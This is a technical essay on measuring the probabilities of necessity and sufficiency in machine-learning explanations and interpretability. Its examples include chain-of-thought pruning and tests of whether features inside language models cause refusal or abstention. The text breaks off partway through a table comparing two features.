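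A single importance score missed some of this. The word "Muslims" had almost the same average SHAP value in two of the classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, but one classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores for the word were 0.82 and 0.41. Six classifiers and two words are a small sample, but this is good evidence that measuring necessity and sufficiency separately can give developers useful information. Other single scores can also hide the difference between the two. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) proposes an explanation score for rare events and shows that a high value is evidence of necessity, although the probability of sufficiency can be small even when the score is close to 1.

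### A two-stage test for PNS

In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) aim to estimate PNS itself for features of images and graphs. Their method, FANS, treats perturbing a chosen set of features as the cause and a change in the model's prediction above a small threshold as the outcome. When FANS perturbs a set, each feature in it has a probability of one half of being replaced by a baseline value.

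Chen and colleagues count any perturbation other than the cause as the absence of the cause, and approximate this by perturbing all the features outside the chosen set. If absence meant leaving the input alone, the prediction could never change without the cause. PN would then always be 1, and PNS would just be the share of perturbations that change the prediction, which is close to what simpler methods already measure.

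The test then works as follows.

1. For PN, FANS resamples a pool of real inputs. It favours those that resemble the input under study on the chosen features and whose prediction changes when it perturbs those features.
2. It returns to the unperturbed version of each resampled input, perturbs the *other* features and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The average is PN.
3. For PS, FANS resamples the pool again. It now favours inputs that resemble the one under study on the other features and whose prediction stays the same when it perturbs those.
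4. It perturbs the chosen features of each resampled input and counts how often the prediction changes. The average is PS.
5. It weights PN and PS by the estimated frequency of the two situations and adds them, following the equation that links the three probabilities.

Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains both the word "prize" and a link. Every message in the pool has both, along with a greeting that the filter ignores. The chosen feature is "prize". When FANS perturbs it, the word is deleted half the time, which changes the verdict. In the second step, FANS perturbs the link and the greeting. The link remains half the time, leaving the verdict the same, so PN is 0.5. PS is also 0.5, because perturbing "prize" again changes the verdict half the time. If the two kinds of perturbation are equally common, each of the two situations has a frequency of 0.25, which gives a PNS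 of 0.25.

By the same steps, the greeting scores 0, and "prize" and the link together score 0.75. These scores sensibly favour the set that contains everything the filter uses, but they don't measure what PNS usually measures. Every message in the pool is flagged with the word and would not be flagged without it, so the PNS of "prize" for the flag is 1. FANS gives the word 0.25 because the link matters too.

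Chen and colleagues define a feature set's importance as the highest PNS obtainable by adjusting two settings: how closely the resampled inputs must resemble the original, and how large a change in prediction counts. FANS instead fixes the first setting with a standard statistical formula and the second by measuring how much tiny random noise changes the predictions. The number it reports is therefore an estimate of PNS for one choice of settings, not the maximum or a bound.

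In tests on six datasets, FANS beat the competing methods on most measures. On handwritten digits, its error on a measure of faithfulness to the model was 47% lower than the next best. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, its lead on another faithfulness measure was only 0.16%. On a dataset with a known correct explanation, FANS recovered 58% of the most important features, while two competing methods recovered 60% and 62%. When Chen and colleagues removed the necessity half of the method, the chosen sets tended to include redundant features. When they removed the sufficiency half, the sets tended to leave out features that mattered. The two halves therefore have different effects, as with the hate-speech scores. None of the measures tests whether FANS's estimate of PNS is close to the true value.

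### Reasoning about numbers

The cause can also be a fact in a problem that a language model has to solve. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) uses arithmetic problems for which PN and PS can be calculated exactly, and compares these values with those implied by language models' answers. In the simplest problem, the cause is that a number is divisible by 3 and the outcome is that it is divisible by 6.

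Sixty-six numbers from 1 to 400 are divisible by 6. None of them would be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Another 267 numbers are not divisible by 3. If they were, and nothing else about them changed, the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6, so PS is 134/267, or about 0.50. González and Nori asked the models both plain and hypothetical questions about each number. The answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505.

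Such a close match does not guarantee correct answers. A model that answered the hypothetical question wrong for all 267 numbers, with yes for the 133 odd ones and no for the 134 even ones, would have a PS of 133/267, which also rounds to 0.50. González and Nori catch such errors by also reporting error rates for individual numbers.

They calculate PN and PS with the formulas that require monotonicity. This assumption holds for divisibility, since being divisible by 3 never stops a number from being divisible by 6. It fails for the paper's second problem, where the cause is the first of three whole numbers from 1 to 8 being even, and the outcome is their sum being even. An even first number makes the sum even when the other two add up to an even number and odd when they don't, so the cause prevents the outcome as often as it produces it.

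Half of the sums are even whether the first number is even or odd, so the formulas, which return lower bounds, give 0 for both PN and PS. By definition, both are 1. When the first number and the sum are both even, making the first number odd would make the sum odd, and when both are odd, making the first number even would make the sum even.

### Pruning a chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and often include steps they don't need. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses PNS to decide which steps to keep. The cause is one step of the chain, and the outcome is a correct final answer. PNS is the probability that the original chain leads to the correct answer and the chain altered by replacing that step does not.

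The algorithm requires the correct answer in advance and prunes a chain only if the full chain produces that answer. For each step, a model writes a replacement with a different meaning and continues the reasoning from there, several times. Another model scores the resulting chains, and the estimated PNS is 1 minus the average score. The algorithm keeps the step if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

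Yu and colleagues justify the estimate with a proof that doesn't need monotonicity. The bounds in the previous section show why it works. Let a be the rate of correct answers with the original chain and b the rate with the altered one. PNS is at least a − b and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. If a is 1, both bounds equal 1 − b, so PNS must be 1 − b.

But the algorithm sets a to 1 after a single correct answer. If the original chain leads to the correct answer 80% of the time and the altered chain 50% of the time, PNS lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The formula 1 − b gives the upper limit, 0.5. A formula derived in the paper's appendix, which assumes monotonicity, gives the lower limit, 0.3. The gap may be small in practice, since the answer usually appears near the end of a complete chain and the model will nearly always repeat it.

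Monotonicity would be a strange assumption here anyway, because it requires that replacing a step with a wrong one never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Yu and colleagues were partly motivated by "overthinking", in which extra steps make a model's answers worse, and changing a step could well help then. Their version of exogeneity is easier to accept, because it requires each step to depend only on the question and the earlier steps, and a language model does write each token from the text before it.

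The scoring model causes a bigger departure from the definition because it rates whether a chain is coherent and logical as well as whether the answer is right. If the altered chain reaches the correct answer by clumsy reasoning, its score may drop, which would make the original step look more necessary than it was. The reported PNS is therefore a proxy for the probability in the definition.

The pruned chains are much shorter. The table shows results for the chains themselves, for prompts that use them as worked examples, and for training on them. Lengths are in words.

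| Use and model | Benchmark | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains before and after pruning, Qwen | GSM-8k (school maths) | 114 → 27 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| Chains before and after pruning, DeepSeek | AIME (competition maths) | 3,053 → 1,639 | 79.2% → 92.6% |
| Full or pruned examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 | MATH-500 | 599 → 137 | 93.2% → 96.2% |
| Full or pruned examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 282 → 197 | 84.0% → 81.2% |
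| Before and after training on pruned chains, DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH-500 | 1,325 → 1,041 | 84.6% → 91.7% |
| Before and after training on pruned chains, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 1,442 → 912 | 76.4% → 78.2% |

The top two rows come from the algorithm that had the correct answers, so they show how well it builds examples, not how well a model would answer new questions. The other rows are a fairer test. Yu and colleagues also trained each small model on the same 1,229 chains without pruning. For DeepScaleR, this lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 82.8%, so pruning helped. For R1-Distill-Qwen, it raised accuracy to 81.6%, higher than with the pruned chains, but the answers were about 60% longer.

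Pruning evidently removes a great deal of text, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. It is less clear that these benefits come from using PNS. When a equals 1, PNS is how often the answer fails when the step is replaced, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on measures such as ablation accuracy, but their experiments do not test pruning by any such measure.

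### Responsibility and the inactive route

In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) argue that PNS can identify the wrong cause. Their example is a fictional bank that checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. Among those it checks, it lends to 90% of women with good credit and to 5% of men with bad credit. Alice, who has bad credit, is refused a loan.

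With good credit, Alice would have had a 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of a loan. If she had been a man with bad credit, her chance would have been 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Since the bank never lends to women with bad credit, these are also the PNS values for her credit and her gender. PNS therefore ranks her credit above her gender. Urbaniak and colleagues object that the bank never looked at Alice's credit, so her gender should rank first.

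Their alternative, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), borrows an idea from the philosophy of causation. The analyst lists the suspected causes and some "witnesses", which are facts that may be held fixed while a suspected cause changes. PCI repeatedly draws random sets of suspected causes and witnesses. For each draw, it tests whether the outcome persists when the drawn causes keep their actual values, and whether it changes when they take other values. The score averages the results over these draws and over the randomness in the causal model.

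For Alice, the witness is that she did not fail a credit check. If she were a man and this fact stayed fixed, her chance of a loan would rise from 4.5% to about 90%, because the bank would probably check her credit and she couldn't fail. PCI then ranks gender above credit. Without witnesses, it ranks credit first, as PNS does. This fits Urbaniak and colleagues' description of PNS as a special case of PCI, since PCI's two questions are the ones in the definition of PNS when there are no witnesses, one suspect and one alternative value.

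The example is weaker than it looks, however. To hold the witness at its actual value, an analyst must know that the bank did not check Alice, and Pearl's PN can use that fact too. Among women with bad credit whom the bank did not check, better credit would have changed nothing, so the PN of credit is 0. The PN of gender stays above 0.04, because the bank would probably have checked a man and occasionally lends to men who fail. PN therefore ranks gender first without any witness. The figures of 0.18 and 0.045 are correct answers to a different question, namely which change would most have improved the chances of someone like Alice before the bank decided whether to check her.

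Witnesses do change the result in a stricter version of the story, where the bank checks every man and no women and never lends to anyone who fails the check. Neither better credit nor a different gender would then have got Alice a loan, so PN is 0 for both. Holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a check still singles out gender as the cause. But this requires imagining a man with bad credit who is checked and does not fail, which the bank's rules make impossible.

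PCI performs well on the practical problem it was designed for. Exact methods for finding causes in the philosophical sense must search every possible set of witnesses, and in Urbaniak and colleagues' benchmark the exact search hit the 60-minute limit at 17 variables. PCI reached its limit somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and at 89 variables it identified the correct causes 85% of the time. In a simulated epidemic, it assigned a lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks, whereas removing one measure at a time could not distinguish them.

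PCI also avoids assuming monotonicity, but it requires a complete causal model, including how chance enters each step. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that many such models can fit the same data equally well. In the refusal example, a fitted model would give one average in the range of 0.35 to 0.53, depending on its assumptions. Urbaniak and colleagues suggest that sceptical readers look at the spread of the scores instead of the average.

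The Tian–Pearl bounds, by contrast, assume nothing about causal structure, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) points out. That paper takes an intermediate approach, adding whatever causal knowledge is available as constraints on the bounds. This seems more honest when only part of a mechanism is known, since whatever remains unknown still shows up as a range.

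### Features inside a model

These methods alter words, pixels, entries in a loan application, links in a graph, steps of written reasoning or facts in an arithmetic problem. None of them changes a language model's activations. Chain-of-thought pruning comes closest to explaining the behaviour of a modern language model, but it changes the text the model reads.

Some work applies these probabilities to what other kinds of models learn. Wang and Jordan, in a 2021 paper that Urbaniak and colleagues cite, used them to turn desirable properties of a learned representation, such as not depending on spurious patterns, into criteria that a computer can check. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses PNS to train classifiers that learn new categories in stages. Neither paper tries to measure how often a particular direction or sparse-autoencoder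 unit makes a language model refuse or deceive.

To compute the PNS of a model's feature, researchers have to decide what the model looks like without that feature, just as Balkır and colleagues had to decide what a sentence looks like without a word. Setting the feature to zero, replacing it with its average and patching in its value from another input may each give a different PNS.

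## Stating a claim about a feature so that it has a probability

The claim "this feature causes refusal" has no probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) until someone specifies which prompts it covers, what it means for the feature to be present or absent, how to switch the feature between those states, and what counts as refusing.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call for similar precision in interpretability claims generally. They use refusal to show that neither a correlation nor a change in the overall refusal rate can settle a counterfactual question, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. PN, PS and PNS all depend on the answers to such questions, so a claim must define both potential outcomes for every case.

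### Five choices

The first choice is what to count as a case. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the prompt and the intervention determine the output, so each prompt is one case. If the model samples its tokens at random, it may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so a case is a prompt together with its random draws. When patching copies a value from another prompt, the claim must also specify how that prompt is chosen. In an example from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), each of several internal variables has some chance of taking its value from another input. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% makes the intervention much more severe, which changes the claim being tested.

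The feature then needs two values, one for "absent" and one for "present". Zero is a good choice for "absent" if the feature is a sparse-autoencoder unit, because the unit is at zero on most prompts. Zero works less well for a direction, because the activation's component along it is rarely zero on ordinary prompts, even harmless ones. The value for "present" is harder to choose, because steering can push a feature to any strength.

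The claim must also specify the rule that writes these values into the model, because different rules may have different effects even when they set the same value. Medical researchers call this problem multiple versions of a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which could mean a week or three months, with or without formula, and each version could affect an infant's weight differently. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial in which rehabilitation might improve leg function by making patients more active. The analysis must assume that every way of bringing a patient to a given level of activity has the same effect, which the article describes as at best approximately true.

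For a feature, the rule must specify which layers and tokens to edit. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, removed one refusal direction from Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small Google chat model, in two ways. Setting the direction's component to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusal by 5 percentage points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45 points on the same 100 prompts. The rule must also specify whether later components recompute after the edit or the researcher holds them at their original values. Kadu and colleagues compare this to the difference between a total and a direct effect in statistics.

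The outcome needs a definition and a method for judging whether it occurred. Che and Li also steered Gemma with a sparse-autoencoder unit that makes it decline factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. A rule that looks for set phrases counted 369 of 400 steered responses as declining, while an OpenAI model with fixed instructions counted 316. Their counts for the unsteered responses were close, at 130 and 132, so steering raised the rate by 60 percentage points according to the phrase rule and 46 according to the OpenAI model. Che and Li checked the OpenAI model's judgments against human labels for 574 responses and found a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

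Finally, the claim must specify a prompt distribution. A feature might cause most refusals of requests for weapons instructions and still have a PNS near zero over a chatbot's ordinary traffic, because the model refuses so little of that traffic.

With every choice filled in, and with invented numbers, the claim might read:

> Gemma 2 2B-IT, decoding greedily, receives each of 400 listed requests, weighted equally. The feature is the component of the residual stream along a published direction, at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt. It counts as present at 40 or above and absent otherwise. Where the feature is absent, the developer makes it present by setting it to 55, its average over requests that the model refuses. Where it is present, the developer makes it absent by setting it to 20, its average over requests that the model answers. Nothing else changes at that layer, and later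 layers recompute. A named judge with fixed instructions decides which outputs are refusals. On 31% of the requests, the model refuses with the feature present and does not refuse with it absent.

The 31% is the PNS. Under this rule, a request runs unedited if the feature already has the required status, so consistency holds automatically. But "present" covers every value from 40 upwards, so the claim is about crossing that threshold. It doesn't cover what would happen if the developer set the feature to the same strength on every request.

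### Why the "on" value matters most

In earlier work, Javier Ferrando and colleagues identified the unit that makes Gemma decline factual questions and found that it tends to be active on names the model lacks information about. When Che and Li steered with it at roughly twice the size of the whole residual stream, the share of questions the model declined rose from 33% to 79%.

They then edited the unit at a single token, the last one in the name, on 400 new questions. Without intervention, its value there never exceeded 31.7. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, raised the share of declined questions from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Setting it to 117.8, the level the published steering reaches, raised the share to 49.0%. The two tests differed only in the value set, and only the value beyond the natural range had a clear effect.

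A value that never occurs naturally also undermines the Tian–Pearl bounds, which use ordinary runs to measure what the model does when the feature is present. If "present" means 117.8, the feature is never present in an ordinary run, and PN has no cases to average over. A researcher could instead count a natural value of 25 as "present" too, but that assumes the model gives the same output at 25 as at 117.8, which Che and Li's results make hard to believe.

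The bounds on PNS from experiments alone still hold, although they describe the effect of extreme steering and are not very informative about the feature's ordinary role. The bounds on PN also hold if "present" means naturally present, because they use only the ablation experiment and the ordinary runs. Consistency holds for ablation because ablating a sparse-autoencoder unit that is already at zero changes nothing. The bounds on PS and the combined bounds on PNS rely on the steering result, so they are no longer valid.

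Published rates can sometimes reveal the problem. Tian and Pearl showed that under consistency

P(x,y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x,y')

The lower limit is the share of prompts that the model must still refuse, and the upper limit is one minus the share that it must still answer. Of all the prompts in the earlier refusal example, 40% had the feature naturally present and were refused, and another 10% had it and were answered. The refusal rate under steering must therefore be between 0.40 and 0.90, and the developer's figure of 0.55 is within those limits.

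Now suppose the developer steers harder and the model refuses 94% of prompts. Out of every 100 prompts, 10 naturally had the feature and received an answer. Consistency requires all 10 to receive an answer again, which leaves at most 90 refusals. With 94 refusals, at least four of those 10 must have changed from an answer to a refusal, even though they already had the feature.

A developer who skipped the check might not notice the problem, because putting 0.94 into the formula for PNS gives a range of 0.74 to 0.80, which looks unusually precise. The formula for PS, however, gives a lower bound of 1.10, which is impossible for a probability. A rate can also fail the check by being too low. If steering turned many outputs into nonsense and the judge counted only 35% as refusals, at least five of the original 40 refusals would have disappeared.

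A check may fail simply because the two sets of rates come from different prompts. For example, a developer might have measured ordinary refusals on harmful requests but steered the model on harmless ones.

Passing the check is weak evidence of consistency. The two limits differ by the share of prompts on which the feature is naturally absent. For a unit that is active on 1% of prompts, the limits are 0.99 apart, so nearly any steering result passes. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) states the same inequality for subgroups, which suggests a stronger test. Among prompts where the feature is naturally present, the limits are equal, so steering must leave the refusal rate unchanged. Better still, the researcher can steer those prompts one at a time and count how many outputs change.

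*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, steering produces activations that no prompt can produce, which might seem to rule out consistency. A model's length limit allows only finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Moving one of these points along a steering direction almost never lands it on another. Even a direction chosen to force a match at one token will almost surely fail to match at the next.

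But the theorem concerns exact matches. Mild steering misses every natural point just as surely as severe steering does, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Che and Li acknowledge that setting one feature to a natural value can still create an unnatural combination with everything else. Consistency is a weaker condition, because it never requires a match with some other prompt.

### Installing, removing and rescuing natural values

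Che and Li built three tests around values that features take on real inputs. Each test compares a target prompt, on which the behaviour is more likely, with a comparison prompt. For knowledge abstention, their term for declining a factual question without giving a substantive answer, the target asks about an entity the model doesn't know and the comparison asks about one it does. Let c₁ be the target and c₀ the comparison, let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on them, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on prompt c with the feature set to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt in ordinary runs:

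contrast = mean[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison prompt, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li report each effect as a fraction of the contrast:

installation = mean[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / contrast

removal = mean[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / contrast

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier point in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher leaves that edit in place, restores the feature's natural value further on and measures how much of the behaviour returns. If Y_U is the behaviour after the earlier edit alone and Y_UR the behaviour after the restoration, then

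rescue = mean[Y_UR − Y_U] / mean[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

Che and Li call the installation fraction the feature's sufficiency strength. The feature's use strength is the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, because either test can miss a feature that the model uses.

For example, Che and Li computed a direction in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct as the average difference between known and unknown entities. In ordinary runs, the model abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installing the direction's "unknown" value in the questions about known entities raised abstentions from 120 to 280, an installation fraction of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing that value from the questions about unknown entities lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, a fraction of 12/179, or 0.07. The earlier edit cut abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring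 the direction raised them to 262, a rescue fraction of 13/50, or 0.26.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known–unknown direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, unknown-entity unit | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Gemma, known-entity unit | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Pythia, agreement features, decoder rule | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
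| Pythia, agreement features, encoder rule | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The Llama and Gemma directions have the same label but show opposite patterns. Installing Llama's direction is nearly sufficient for abstention, but removing it at that token has little effect. Removing Gemma's direction has a larger effect, while installing it reproduces only about a quarter of the contrast. The two sparse-autoencoder units have little effect in either test, and none of their four results is clearly different from zero.

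The known-entity unit also failed a test in which the prompt's wording, rather than steering, created the contrast. Asking about a game by its common name instead of a rare abbreviation made Gemma's answers 11.2 percentage points more accurate across 500 pairs of names. Copying the whole residual stream at that token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the unit's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so something else in those activations carried the benefit of the common name.

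Two other results suggest that the tests are strong enough to detect effects, so gentle testing may not explain the weak results above. Setting a refusal direction to its average value on refused prompts, well within its natural range, raised refusal by 29 percentage points. The strongest results came from 147 features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Che and Li measured the difference between the logits of verb forms such as "is" and "are" on 232 pairs of prompts with new nouns.

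The agreement features also show how much the writing rule matters. The decoder rule adds each feature's direction to the residual stream in proportion to the requested change, but the autoencoder may not return exactly the requested values when it reads the edited activations. The encoder rule searches for an edit for which the autoencoder returns those values to within 0.001. It is far more accurate by that measure, but its installation and rescue fractions are lower. Later layers read the residual stream, not the autoencoder's output, so an edit can produce the requested feature values and still be a poorer copy of the natural state. "Setting the features to their natural values" can therefore mean at least two different interventions, each with its own potential outcomes.

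### Fractions of a contrast and counts of cases

Opposite changes cancel out in Che and Li's fractions, as in any average effect, but not in PNS, which counts cases. For Gemma, Che and Li also published the number of answers that changed in each direction, and these counts are enough to calculate PN, PS and PNS.

Gemma abstained on 86 of the 148 questions about unknown entities. When Che and Li removed the natural value of the known–unknown direction, Gemma answered 28 of those 86, so PN is 28/86, or 0.33. Gemma answered 103 of the 148 questions about known entities, and installing the direction made it abstain on 15 of those, so PS is 15/103, or 0.15. Over all 296 questions, the direction caused abstention on 43, so PNS is 43/296, or 0.15, and it prevented abstention on seven.

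| Gemma feature | Removal fraction | PN | Installation fraction | PS | PNS | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known–unknown direction | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Unknown-entity unit | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Known-entity unit | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The removal fraction of 0.61 is nearly twice the PN because PN divides by all 86 abstentions, while the removal fraction divides by only 41. Gemma also abstains on 45 of the questions about known entities, and the removal fraction subtracts these from the 86. Reading 0.61 as "removing the direction stops 61% of abstentions" therefore greatly overstates the effect.

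The fractions can also understate how many answers change. They suggest almost no effect for the unknown-entity unit, but installing or removing its value changed 40 of the 296 answers. The unit caused abstention in 24 cases and prevented it in 16. These changes don't show that the unit has an important role, because some questions may be so close to the borderline that any small edit would change the answer. Random edits of the same size would show how many, but Che and Li compared against random features only for the agreement features. Without such a comparison, a PNS of 0.08 is hard to interpret.

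For Llama, only totals are available, so we can only put bounds on PS and PN. Llama originally answered 280 of the questions on which the direction was later installed. Installing it raised the total number of abstentions in that set by 160, so PS is at least 160/280, or 0.57. After the direction was removed, Llama answered 113 of the questions about unknown entities. PN is therefore at most 113/299, or 0.38, which assumes that Llama originally abstained on all 113. The direction is thus more sufficient than necessary on these questions, however the individual answers changed.

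Counting each case as a yes or no also loses information about how strong the model's preference is. Installing the agreement features led Pythia to prefer the target verb in 229 of 232 pairs under the decoder rule and in 230 under the encoder rule. But the preference was noticeably weaker under the encoder rule, with an installation fraction of 0.80 compared with 0.95 under the decoder rule.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

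Even a fully specified claim rests on assumptions, and Lin and Liu list those that interpretability papers tend to leave out. For activation patching, these include the assumptions that the patched components account for every causal pathway, that patching does not activate otherwise dormant circuits, and that the metric reflects the behaviour of interest.

A PNS doesn't require all of these. The 31% in the example claim would be correct even if other features also caused refusals or the edit worked through a dormant circuit, although in the second case nobody could conclude that the model ordinarily relies on the feature. But the judge must be accurate, because the 31% is wrong if the judge labels cautious answers as refusals.

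Lin and Liu audited ten papers in detail. None included a test that could have shown its assumptions to be false, and only three included even a partial sensitivity analysis. Lin and Liu propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For a claim about a feature, consistency is a good assumption to test, because the test only requires a second run on prompts where the feature is already present.

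Lin and Liu's proposal might be hard to enforce. Two people who read the abstracts of 30 papers agreed only 57% of the time on how fully each one disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, but the disagreement may come partly from their coding rules.

Work with sparse autoencoders also assumes that the dictionary has found the model's own units, though another dictionary might divide the same activations differently. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the dictionary affects a feature's necessity. They chose features that respond to a single token (a word or word fragment), because the feature for the same token is easy to find in another dictionary. They set each feature to zero and measured how far the logit of its token fell. In 178 of 208 layers, across several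 models and families of autoencoder, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated comparable features of other kinds.

"Necessary" is a much weaker claim here than a high PN. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the result was significant in all 26 layers, but the median drop was only 0.0024 logits. A drop that small would change the model's top-ranked token only if the top two tokens were almost tied.

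The families differed more in how often tokens recovered after ablation. Cho and colleagues counted a token as recovered if its rank, read from the same layer, was at most twice its rank before ablation. This happened for 96% to 98% of features in LlamaScope, a family of dictionaries for Llama models, but for only 62% to 71% in the GemmaScope dictionaries for two Gemma models. The figure for a third Gemma model was 91%. Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so the language model changed along with the dictionary, although their summary presents the contrast with LlamaScope as one between dictionaries for the same model.

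A fairer comparison uses 627 pairs of features from the same Gemma model, matched by token and layer. One feature in each pair came from GemmaScope and the other from a family called BatchTopK, which limits how many units can be active. Ablating the GemmaScope feature lowered its token's rank by 196 places on average, and ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 278. The gap was much wider in the first 19 layers, where the average drop was 112 places for GemmaScope and 324 for BatchTopK.

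Cho and colleagues then tested whether the activation function, the rule that decides which units are active, explains this gap. They compared 142 matched pairs from dictionaries of equal size that used either TopK, which also limits the number of active units, or JumpReLU, the function in GemmaScope. The JumpReLU features did more damage, 311 places against 200. Because this reverses the earlier difference, they suggest that the gap comes from other parts of the training recipe.

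That reversal may depend on the measure. The average logit drop across all detected single-token features, not only the matched pairs, was about 0.04 for every JumpReLU dictionary tested. For TopK dictionaries, it was 0.152 with 25 units allowed to be active and fell steadily to 0.036 with 100. By this measure, TopK features could be more necessary than JumpReLU features or slightly less so, depending on the number of active units allowed, which the researcher sets before training.

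How much two dictionaries agree also depends on the token. Cho and colleagues compared how many later layers were disrupted by ablating each feature. GemmaScope and BatchTopK roughly agreed for 93% of pairs involving code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of pairs involving function words, among which they counted the fragment "al". In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the GemmaScope feature for "al" lowered the token's logit by 0.38, while ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. The automatically generated description of the GemmaScope feature is "the word et", and that of the BatchTopK feature is "et al. citation abbreviation". The two features may not be active on the same text, so the set of prompts on which "the feature for al" is present may also depend on the dictionary.

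## Counting causes by running the same prompt twice

Maringgele points out that researchers can observe at most one of the two potential outcomes for any patient, which Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Giving a drug on Monday and withholding it on Tuesday doesn't solve the problem, because Tuesday's patient has already taken Monday's dose. Knowing more about the average patient doesn't solve it either. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites Pearl's finding that even a full causal diagram, with a probability for every step, can give only ranges for PN and PS.

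A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next. Asiaee describes the input as the only thing that enters the network from outside, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produce the same activations and output. With greedy decoding, this holds for the whole response. A researcher can therefore run a prompt with the feature, run it again without the feature, and see both potential outcomes. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) can then be calculated by counting the prompts on which the behavior occurs with the feature but not without it.

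*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) says that "everyone agrees" on this method for deterministic models. Beckers adds that setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero makes a model only approximately deterministic. Rounding errors can vary with how the hardware groups its calculations, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. It is therefore worth running the unedited prompts twice first, to see how many outputs change without any edit.

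### The procedure

1. Write out the claim in full, as described in the previous section.
2. Run each prompt unedited. Record whether the feature was naturally present and whether the model refused.
3. Run each prompt again with the feature switched to its other status, and have the same judge assess the output.
4. Compare the two outputs and assign the prompt to one of the four response types.
5. Divide the number of prompts where the feature causes refusal by the total. This is PNS.

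Two runs per prompt are enough because, by consistency, the unedited run already shows one of the potential outcomes. Suppose a researcher tests feature A this way on 100 prompts, 60 of which naturally contain it.

| Response type | A naturally present | A naturally absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes refusal | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| A prevents refusal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The model always refuses | 15 | 15 | 30 |
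| The model never refuses | 5 | 15 | 20 |

PN comes from the prompts where A was naturally present. The model refused 50 of those 60 in the unedited runs, and removing A stopped 35 of the refusals, so PN is 35/50, or 0.70. PS comes from the prompts where A was naturally absent. The model answered 20 of those 40, and adding A turned five of the answers into refusals, so PS is 5/20, or 0.25. PNS combines both groups over all 100 prompts, so it is (35 + 5)/100, or 0.40. A researcher who only ablates the feature can calculate PN, but must also add the feature to the other 40 prompts to calculate PS and PNS.

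The count is meaningful only if the code makes the intended edit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) audited code for removing a single attention head from GPT-2 small. A natural way to write this code zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. That doesn't isolate the intended head, so paired runs would give an exact count for the wrong edit.

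### Two features with the same average effect

Now compare A with a feature B on the same 100 prompts.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
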